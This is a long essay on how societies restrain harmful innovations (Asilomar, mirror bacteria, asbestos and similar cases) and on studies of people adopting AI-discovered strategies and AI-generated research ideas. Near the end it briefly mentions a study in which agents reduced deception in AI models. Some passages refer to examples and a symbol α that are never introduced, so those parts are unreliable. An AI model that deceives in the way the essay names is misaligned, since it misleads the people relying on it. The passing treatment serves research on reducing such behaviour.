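### Asilomar and the first genetic engineering

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to join DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals to DNA that could multiply in gut bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, who taught there, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer if they escaped. Berg postponed that part of the work.

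By 1973 other researchers had a simple method, known as recombinant DNA, for moving genes into bacteria. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier work would require sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

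The researchers could imagine an accident but couldn't say how likely it was. The meeting had no legal authority. Lawyers warned the participants that they might have to pay damages if someone fell ill, which seems to have helped them agree. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants, so a biologist who ignored them could lose the money to run a laboratory.

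The bacteria that people feared have never caused a known outbreak. Later experiments suggested that the risk was much lower than it had seemed, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules in 1979. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can halt promising research before anyone gets hurt, but very weak evidence that halting it prevented a disaster. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the whole affair as a mistake.

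The organisers also left a large gap in the restraint by keeping biological weapons off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme to make such weapons with the new methods.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with "left-handed" proteins and "right-handed" DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It could work just as well as an ordinary bacterium, but other organisms would have trouble recognising it, much as a left hand doesn't fit a right-handed glove.

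Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria. The researchers couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of all plant and animal species. Most of the 38 scientists who signed the article had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

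The idea that mirror organisms would be immune to attack was in print by 1992, but it had little effect. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that public funders in the United States, China and Europe later supported work towards mirror cells or complex mirror systems. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation awarded $4 million for such a project that year.

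The suggestion to examine the risks of mirror life came from someone at Open Philanthropy, a large private funder. Ornes reports that in 2019 the organisation began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study this and other biological dangers. Assessing the threat required combined knowledge of immune systems, ecology and synthetic biology, which hardly anyone has. The technical report behind the 2024 article runs to about 300 pages. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the report warns that well-meant research would probably have led to mirror life eventually if no one had raised serious objections.

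Evolution can't produce a mirror bacterium, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once. Researchers, however, can approach one through steps that are each useful. Mirror proteins may make longer-lasting medicines, and other biologists want to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts for unrelated reasons. The danger arises only when these two lines of work are combined. One premise of the built-in check is that small steps are supposed to be safe, but this offers little protection here because no step before the last would do noticeable harm.

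### What has happened since the warning

Scientists have responded quickly. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers at a new meeting at Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks would not be severe. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. Two of the 2024 article's signatories, writing for Think Global Health, say that to their knowledge all research aimed at creating mirror life has stopped. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the article's analysis and supported its main findings.

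Funders and official bodies have not gone as far. Several American funders have said they won't pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and in *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board calls for clear red lines and a global forum to define them. But in February 2026 the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had yet imposed a moratorium.

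One reason is that people disagree about where to draw the line. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome would make mirror medicines much easier to manufacture, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Fady would prefer that nobody built a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if nobody put it into a cell. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may defend their own research even if it would help others create mirror bacteria.

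The size of the danger is also unclear. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immune systems is less certain. Some of the sugars that immune systems use to recognise foreign cells already vary in handedness between species, so those systems may be better prepared than the warning implies. Researchers could test this with mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, and Fady's organisation has drawn up a list of such experiments. Doing them soon seems clearly worthwhile, since the results could justify stricter rules or show that some of the present caution is unnecessary.

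GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, raises the question of who funds the warnings. Much of the recent money has come from philanthropies and networks concerned with human extinction. That is a reason to want independent reviews like the German one, but the public funders that backed the original research should face the same scrutiny.

By late 2026 the discussion had turned to government policy. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research organisation RAND, urge the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, and to work with China as well as its allies. They argue that waiting for signs of trouble won't work, because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. They also expect that some scientists may try to create it anyway,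 perhaps because they don't believe the warnings. In November, Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, still described mirror life as hypothetical and perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported the same month that scientists may now be able to detect it. Detection would help enforce a ban, but might come too late to stop an organism already spreading.

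For now, funders have most of the power to prevent the creation of mirror life, because the work is so expensive. A brief by the Congressional Research Service (2025) cites an estimate that creating it within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which took about 13 years and cost almost $3.8 billion. Cuéllar and colleagues think $500 million to $1 billion might speed up the work. Few organisations could spend even the lower sum without anyone noticing. Funders will have less influence if the work becomes much cheaper.

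The mirror bacteria case is encouraging, but it has been an easy test in one respect, because scientists lose little by giving up the bacteria. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without them. General Motors, by contrast, would have lost a very profitable product. Recombinant DNA was also valuable, and researchers resumed most of that work within a couple of years.

### Are these cases typical?

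The best-known collection of such histories is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. It covers lead and CFCs, and many of its other cases look similar. For example, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999.

But the collection focuses on hazards that people recognised too late, so we can't use it to estimate how often that happens. Suppose inventors come up with 1,000 harmful products and drop 950 of them within a year, while the other 50 become famous. A historian who studies only those 50 will conclude that the check always fails, although it worked 95% of the time. Still, 95% may not be good enough, because a single product like leaded petrol may do more damage than the 950 would have done together.

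Harms that people avoid usually leave little trace. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, is an exception because countries treated it differently. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, before its withdrawal in 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept refusing to approve it without better evidence from the manufacturer, and the country had very few cases. If every country had refused, historians would probably never mention the drug. Kelsey was at first worried about nerve damage rather than birth defects, so a demand for evidence can prevent a harm that nobody has thought of.

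The opposite bias is also possible, since people may forget false alarms. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms, and judged that only four were. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists still didn't know whether it was. This suggests that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but the finding depends on how Hansen and Tickner judged each case, and it leaves out mistaken warnings that everyone ignored.

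Comparing two harms from the same innovation avoids some of these problems. When the lead additive killed factory workers, people responded within weeks, but the slow poisoning of the public continued for decades. Manufacturers replaced the older refrigerator gases because leaks killed people in their homes, and the replacement damaged the atmosphere for nearly half a century before anyone knew. Tributyltin, a chemical in paint that keeps barnacles off boats, followed the same pattern. In the late 1970s it ruined the oyster harvest in Arcachon Bay in France. The oyster farmers could see their losses, and France restricted the paint in 1982. A worldwide ban that also covered large ships, whose damage was less visible, took effect only in 2008.

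In each of these pairs the companies, the technology and the period were much the same, but people corrected the quick, visible, local harm far sooner than the slow, widespread one that was hard to see. Three pairs aren't many, but they fit the argument for a built-in check. People can notice and drop a bad innovation only if they can connect the damage to its cause, and they have a strong reason to drop it when it harms them or their neighbours.

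*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen et al., 2023) offers an explanation of why slow, widespread harms are so persistent. In biology, an evolutionary trap occurs when a behaviour that used to help an animal becomes harmful in new surroundings. Newly hatched turtles, for example, crawl towards street lamps instead of the moonlit sea. The paper describes 14 "Anthropocene traps" in which human societies may do something similar. A practice brings benefits at first, so people expand it and build their lives around it, and by the time the damage is obvious, it is very hard to stop. Leaded petrol fits this pattern well, since manufacturers designed engines around it.

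The researchers judge that 12 of the 14 traps, including chemical pollution, may already be at an advanced stage. Technological autonomy, which covers AI and robots, is one of the two exceptions. The researchers also judge that the traps worsen one another in 45% of possible pairs and weaken one another in only 3%. These figures summarise expert opinions from workshops, not measurements. Because the researchers set out to find traps, their list, like the European collection, can't show what proportion of innovations become traps.

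### What a small community made possible

Both cases of advance restraint depended on a small number of people who could recognise the danger without first seeing damage. These people could also do the work themselves or knew those who could.

Pollack heard about Berg's experiment because a student had to explain it to other biologists, and a phone call was enough to postpone it. Few laboratories could have done the experiment then. Colleagues took the 1974 letter seriously because its signatories included several of the people who had developed the new methods. The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria likewise included some of the people best able to create them. In both cases the researchers also needed grants and their colleagues' good opinion, and they published most of what they did, so a breach would have been hard to hide for long.

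Even a small community can't always control its members. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although leading researchers had called this irresponsible three years earlier. His experiment affected a few children, but one person who made a mirror bacterium might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

AI could weaken several of these conditions. If an AI system can plan an experiment and guide an inexperienced person through it, fewer specialists will hear about the plan, and more people will be able to carry it out. Cuéllar and colleagues mention that AI might help scientists create mirror bacteria sooner. An AI research agent also has no career to lose, so appeals to its reputation wouldn't work, though its developers could train it to refuse dangerous work.

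Those developers might become a new small community. Only a few companies run the most capable models, and if they agreed to block requests for help with building a mirror genome, they could stop many people at once. They can't do this for models that anyone can download and alter. They would also have to know what to block, and a thorough analysis of mirror life came 32 years after the first warning. If asked, AI systems that can combine immunology, ecology and synthetic biology might do such an analysis much faster.

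## Experiments on how people take up machine discoveries

People made all the discoveries in these histories, so they can't show how a community treats a strategy that a machine found. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,155 participants that tested whether people would learn a machine's strategy, and whether later participants who had never seen the machine play would keep using it.

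### A game in which early losses pay off

Each participant saw a network of points with arrows between them and made ten moves along the arrows. A move could cost 50 points or earn 0, 100, 200 or 400. The network was mostly hidden, and participants saw only the arrows leading from points they had already reached. A sensible plan was to go back and forth along arrows worth 200, which earned at most 2,000 points. The best plan was to accept three losses first, because they led to a part of the network with moves worth 400:

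3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

People rarely took paths with three losses. They did so 260 times, whereas random moves would have produced 736 such paths. Practice made first-generation players avoid losses even more. One participant wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

The researchers also trained a program by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to the points they earn. The program played 20,000 practice rounds in about five minutes, while first-generation participants practised on six networks. It first settled on the 200-point plan and later found the better one.

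Brinkmann and colleagues formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. All other players were people. From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves on four networks, repeated them and tried each network themselves. Then they solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

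### Which populations kept the strategy

One of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy, and four others later learned it. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the second generation learned it from the machines. Nine of these populations kept it in every later generation, and six lost it.

These counts make the strategy look more common than it was. A generation counted as having it if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, whatever the other seven scored. The average scores, which the researchers estimated with statistical models, show a smaller effect.

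| Generation | Human-only populations | Mixed populations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First after the machines | 1,482 | 1,887 | 405 |
| Last | 1,586 | 1,815 | 229 |

The difference shrank by more than 40% in three generations. The human-only populations improved, partly because one of them had found the strategy by then, and this accounted for over half of the reduction. Five generations are too few to tell whether the rest of the difference would last.

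Many participants learned both a sequence of moves and the idea behind it. After learning from someone else, 39.8% of participants in the later generations of the mixed populations wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, compared with 1.9% in the human-only populations. The next generation never saw these notes, so each player had to work out the idea from the moves. The other 60% may have copied the moves without understanding them or written vague notes.

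### Copying the top scorer

Payoff-biased copying explains much of this. Of the participants who chose someone to learn from, 86.7% picked the highest scorer on offer. In the generation right after the machines, 90% picked a machine. A machine was nearly always available, since only one of the 56 possible sets of five players left out all three.

By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations could trace a line of teachers back to a machine, even in the six populations that had lost the strategy. A line of teachers can therefore continue after the strategy it first taught is lost. None of the 75 people in the first generation of the mixed populations started a line that lasted to the end.

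Copying the top scorer worked well here because the machines had the best strategy. But it also gave three of the eight players almost all the influence over what later generations learned. If their high scores had been misleading, copying these players would have spread a mistake.

### Difficulty, learnability and visible advantage

Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can have a lasting effect on human culture if people would rarely find it on their own, can learn it, and can see that it works better. They varied these conditions in a simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents, where the first generation included some machines.

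If each attempt at the best strategy succeeds with probability d, then k attempts find it with probability

1 − (1 − d)<sup>k</sup>.

The simulated people made ten attempts each and aimed only 1% of them at the best strategy. If d, the chance that an attempt aimed at that strategy finds it, is 0.1%, then 400 people over 20 generations have a 4% chance of finding it between them. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts and aims half of them at the best strategy has a 39% chance, and one that makes 100,000 is almost certain to succeed. If d is 10%, however, the 400 people have a 98% chance on their own, so a machine adds little.

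People also have to pass the strategy on. Suppose a pupil has a 50% chance of learning it from someone who knows it. If four pupils learn in a chain, each teaching the next, the strategy reaches the last one only 6% of the time. But if eight pupils learn from the same teacher, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one succeeds. Large groups can therefore keep strategies that most members fail to learn, though the hardest ones still died out in the simulations.

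The strategy also tended to disappear when scores were noisy or agents paid little attention to differences in score. Results outside the laboratory are often much noisier than a game score. Some patients recover after a useless treatment and others die after a good one, so doctors can miss a treatment's benefits or harms.

The researchers ran ten rounds of pilot studies to find a suitable game. In one early version, only four out of ten people could reproduce the best strategy even after explicit instructions. In a simplified version, some participants worked out the strategy alone, so the researchers hid the parts of the network that players hadn't reached. The final experiment shows that machines can have a lasting influence, but not how often real discoveries meet the conditions for it. Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example of one that doesn't, because its predictions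 haven't yet given the people who use it new intuitions about how proteins fold.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People can improve a technology without understanding it. In an experiment that Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi published in 2019, students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

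The wheels' average speed rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the last, close to the maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would be faster. Their measured understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

In a second version, students could also pass on a written theory. This didn't make the wheels noticeably faster, because most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Students who inherited a theory about how far the weights should be from the centre mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They learned more about that factor but less about the other, the position of the wheel's centre of mass. An AI system that supplied a partial explanation with its discovery might narrow people's search in the same way.

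*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a challenge to the main result. The original test offered "no difference" as an answer to every question, which was always wrong. Reynaud, Brogniart and their colleagues in France suspected that this option had hidden some of what students knew. They rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding rose as the wheel improved. This makes the original result less secure, though it doesn't show whether better understanding improved the wheel or a better wheel improved understanding.

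Even in the original experiment, students had some understanding. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, a researcher who wasn't involved, who points out that they avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every respect, rather than tinkering at random.

The built-in check depends on what people measure. A poorly understood wheel does no harm, because people only want speed from it and everyone can see how fast it goes. Farmers could improve a pesticide in the same way, by copying whoever had the best harvest, but they wouldn't learn how it affects a river that none of them tested.

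### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from people who spend their lives on a problem, rather than 14 minutes. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how each move affected the chance of winning:

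quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move),

with the chances in percentage points. Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017.

Players also left familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. A move counted as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained. Before superhuman AI, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were still worse on average, but by only 0.09 points.

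Shin and colleagues conclude that memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves after the 20th also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

AlphaGo's influence on openings looks smaller over a longer period. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers more than four centuries of professional games. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes the disruption from AI in these records as modest and short-lived. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already declining as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones.

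Another measure began to change before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly the fates of different groups of stones on the board depend on one another. This interdependence was fairly stable in professional games from 1980 to 2007, then began to rise around the time that programs much weaker than AlphaGo were improving. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. None of these studies has a comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so they can't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed.

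Better play can also come with less variety. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped online chess players by how much AI feedback they had received. Groups that had received more feedback tended to play less varied openings, with a correlation of −0.59. Players who seek a lot of feedback may differ in other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show that AI feedback reduced variety.

Go and chess are well suited to learning from machines because a bad strategy soon loses games and hurts only the player who adopts it.

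### When AI replaces people's own effort

In the model by Zhong and colleagues, AI helps people learn a skill but makes their results more alike, which can slow the whole population's progress if people let AI do most of the work.

Experiments partly support the assumption that variety falls. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The ideas of people who worked without AI were all different, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle". But the effect depends on how people and AI work together. In an experiment where participants repeatedly rewrote one another's stories, networks of people and AI eventually produced more varied stories than networks of AI alone.

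In the model, taking advice from AI leads to faster progress than letting it do the work if

(extra variation lost) / (extra error avoided) > α / [β(0.58 + ln N)].

The left side compares the effects of letting AI do the work with the effects of taking its advice. On the right side, α is still the typical loss in copying, β is the spread of results and N is the number of learners. In the earlier example, letting AI do the work removed an extra 45 percentage points of variation and 30 points of error, so the left side is 1.5. With 1,000 learners, α = 10 and β = 2, the right side is 0.67, so taking advice is better.

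With only ten learners, the right side is 1.74. Both groups then lose skill over time, but the group that lets AI do the work loses it more slowly. The formula implies that large populations can tolerate less loss of variety than small ones, because the best of 1,000 varied attempts is likely to be much further above average than the best of ten. Zhong and colleagues, however, write that large populations can tolerate more. Letting AI do the work also compares better for skills that are hard to copy and leave little room for variation, and Zhong and colleagues give advanced mathematics as an example.

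Even where taking AI's advice is better for progress, individuals do better by letting AI do the work, so this practice spreads unless competition between groups holds it back. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 people divided into three groups. At the start, nobody in the first group used AI, 10% of the second took advice from it, and 10% of the third let it do the work. People compared themselves with someone in their own group 85% of the time and with someone from the whole population otherwise. Taking advice eventually spread through all three groups. Without the groups, letting AI do the work became dominant instead.

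Boundaries between groups matter because the benefits of variety take time to appear. If outsiders' habits spread too quickly, people switch to letting AI do the work before their own group's best members have pulled ahead. In a wider set of simulations, taking advice prevailed only when people reserved more than about 90% of their comparisons for their own group and drew the rest from everyone. With three equal groups, at most about one comparison in 15 would then be with an outsider. Few research fields are so isolated, although scientists may know less about how outsiders use AI than about what those outsiders publish.

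Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model of cultural learning they build on has little direct empirical support. They also note that AI might speed up each round of learning, so that skill reaches a very high level before progress stalls. Their model leaves out external harm, such as the run-off that flows downstream in the weed-control example. Competition between groups can make such harm worse.

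### Testing whether people reject harmful discoveries

In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, a strategy's score was its true value. Players saw the score within minutes, and a good strategy took no points from anyone else. The researchers removed the roughly 9% of networks in which always taking the best immediate reward scored higher than seeking losses. While learning, participants also gained 100 points for each move they copied correctly and lost 100 for each mistake.

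These choices were reasonable for studying whether a good strategy can spread, but they mean the experiment shows only that people adopt strategies with visible rewards, not that they reject harmful ones. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), Eisenmann says that understandable machine discoveries can help people develop new skills. The published article adds that some of these strategies might be undesirable, and that people may have had good reasons, including ethical ones, for not exploring them.

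A direct test could use the same game but add a hidden harm. For example, each 400-point move could take 150 points from a group of bystanders. The best strategy would still earn its user up to 650 points more than the 200-point plan, but the bystanders would lose 1,050, for a net loss of 400. In another version, the harm would fall on the players' own population two generations later. Researchers would tell participants that some strategies might harm others, but not which ones.

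Some populations would see only the players' scores, as in the original experiment. Others would also see the damage, and some of these populations could vote to fine the players who caused it.

The test would also need a harmless strategy that was equally profitable and equally hard to learn. Six of the 15 mixed populations lost an entirely beneficial strategy, so a harmful one might disappear just because people failed to pass it on. If populations dropped the harmful strategy more often than the harmless one, that would be evidence of a built-in check. In some populations, people trained by the researchers, rather than machines, should introduce the strategies to show whether the source matters.

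This would take a larger but still practical experiment. Suppose populations kept the harmless strategy 60% of the time, as before, and the harmful one 30% of the time. Researchers would need about 42 populations for each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 37 people in each population, that makes about 3,100 participants. Paying them at the original rates would cost roughly £9,000, and each further version would add to that.

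If people reject harmful discoveries voluntarily, populations should drop the harmful strategy more often once they can see the damage, even when they can't impose fines. If only fines make a difference, stopping harmful discoveries depends on institutions. If the harmful strategy lasts just as long when people introduce it as when machines do, the problem lies in how people copy, and AI would make it worse mainly by giving them more to copy.

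## Controlled tests of research ideas proposed by AI

Players in the network game saw a strategy's score within minutes, but a research idea has no score when somebody proposes it. To judge ideas from AI systems, researchers can ask experts to rate them, compare them with what people later publish, or carry them out and see what happens. These methods often lead to different judgments.

### Results from 2026

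AI has done best in a test that runs every experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem. The models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, so programming skill made little difference.

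Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37, a wide range), roughly equivalent to taking 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. It also cost only about a thirtieth as much. The best models have doubled their efficiency in using computing time every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

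The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the test doesn't show how an expert working with AI would compare. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the measures of success and the problems, deliberately picking problems with quick feedback. Their results are good evidence that AI can plan experiments towards a given goal, but not that it can choose the goal.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) left more of the choice to the models. They gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with papers people published between January and August 2026. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another.

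The AI proposals often addressed the same problems as human papers but rarely took the same approach. For example, one human paper dealt with slow data transfers inside a large AI model by retraining part of the model. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added software to predict which data the model would need. The difference in approach remained even when up to 17 times as many proposals were generated.

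AI proposals can resemble human research without being good. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from experts. The 11 expert reviewers read 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a 0–100 scale, the proposals scored almost as well as the papers for presentation (58 against 63) but much worse for expected success (50 against 71). Proposals that resembled no human paper had the lowest expected success, which suggests that most were weak ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

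Several factors limit what we can conclude from this gap. Most of the six models were small and fast rather than the best available. Researchers had already carried out and written up the human ideas, so the comparison left out human ideas that had failed early. The reviewers also identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so any prejudice against AI could have affected their scores.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from the scientists' own recent papers. The study used 26 models and obtained usable ratings from 5,259 scientists, mostly in biology and medicine. The models almost never proposed that an expected effect would be absent. People proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, but when they did, there was a 91% chance that none of the models would.

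This matters for the built-in check because testing whether a popular treatment does nothing is one way scientists find out that it should be dropped. A research system that rarely proposes such tests would be better at adding innovations than at removing them.

The evidence on whether AI-generated ideas are as varied as human ones is mixed. Hypotheses from models that reason before answering were about as varied as those of human authors, while other models tended to produce hypotheses that resembled one another. But *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the frontier of a field in the following year, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same work.

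### What happened when people carried out the ideas

The best-known comparison of AI and human ideas is an older study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers to write one idea each for improving how people prompt language models. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same seven topics, including bias, coding and mathematics. Another AI program rewrote every idea in the same style, and a member of the study team checked that the content of the human ideas hadn't changed. In a small trial, experts then did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones.

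In 298 reviews, 79 experts rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ideas and perhaps slightly less feasible. The result made many people think that AI might already be better than experts at the most creative part of research.

The comparison favored AI in one respect. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that each person contributed a single idea, while the AI agent could choose from a large pool. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic and ranked the roughly 200 that remained after near-duplicates were removed. This is a fair test of what an AI system can deliver, since it can easily generate many ideas, but it doesn't show that a typical AI idea is better than a typical human one.

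*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the follow-up, tested whether the ideas worked. It randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, 19 of whom received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the main method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average ratings of the same 43 ideas on a scale from 1 to 10.

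| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every rating at the start and lower at the end. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, so they lost their lead. But the final difference wasn't significant when each idea counted once, so the study doesn't show that the AI ideas were worse.

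Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, and often assumed it would. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Once there were results, reviewers could see that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives. Six of the AI ideas had also included plans for studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic tests, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion.

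How the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. Si and colleagues selected the agent's ranking method by testing how well it predicted which papers a conference would accept. Such a method favours ideas that look good to reviewers, including some that are worse than they look.

Newer systems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet can run their own experiments and learn from the results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a search in which software carried out ideas from GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. Several of the ideas also appeared in recent research papers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. The best methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted.

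These systems can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, whereas Si and colleagues tried each idea once. The gap between how promising an idea looks and how well it works therefore matters much less in fields where an experiment takes an hour. It remains a serious problem where an experiment takes years, because people must choose ideas before they know which ones work.

### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

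Experts often disagree about which research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare AI-written proposals, and estimated that their preferences initially agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement improved with discussion. The team kept only judgments that researchers felt sure about after talking to a colleague, and only pairs with a clear difference in score, which left 92 comparisons with about 77% agreement. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of these, though with so few comparisons that figure could be off by about ten percentage points.

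In a larger test, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons between AI-generated ideas (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Ideation Arena*). The best AI judge agreed with the scientists' overall preferences about 73% of the time. AI judges had particular trouble assessing feasibility, and the human reviewers in the 2024 study had too little information to judge it well.

AI judges may also favour AI ideas. Bao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the novelty of hypotheses from 1 to 9, and it gave AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.7 and the scientists' own 4.4. The study found no evidence of such a difference in experts' ratings. *HindSight* (2026), which compares ideas with later high-impact papers, also found that AI judges overvalue ideas that sound novel and undervalue those that anticipate real research trends. If one AI system proposes ideas and another selects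 them, as in some open-ended searches guided by models of interestingness, the second may fail to correct the first.

Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their preferences better than existing AI judges did. But the scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that seemed likely to be true and resembled their own work, and novelty mattered much less to them. An AI system trained to satisfy these preferences might therefore make research more cautious, even if it could have explored further.

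### How safety tests work

To test the safety of an AI research agent, researchers write requests, give the agent tools, decide how to score its actions, and choose a person or an AI model to judge them. All of these choices affect the result.

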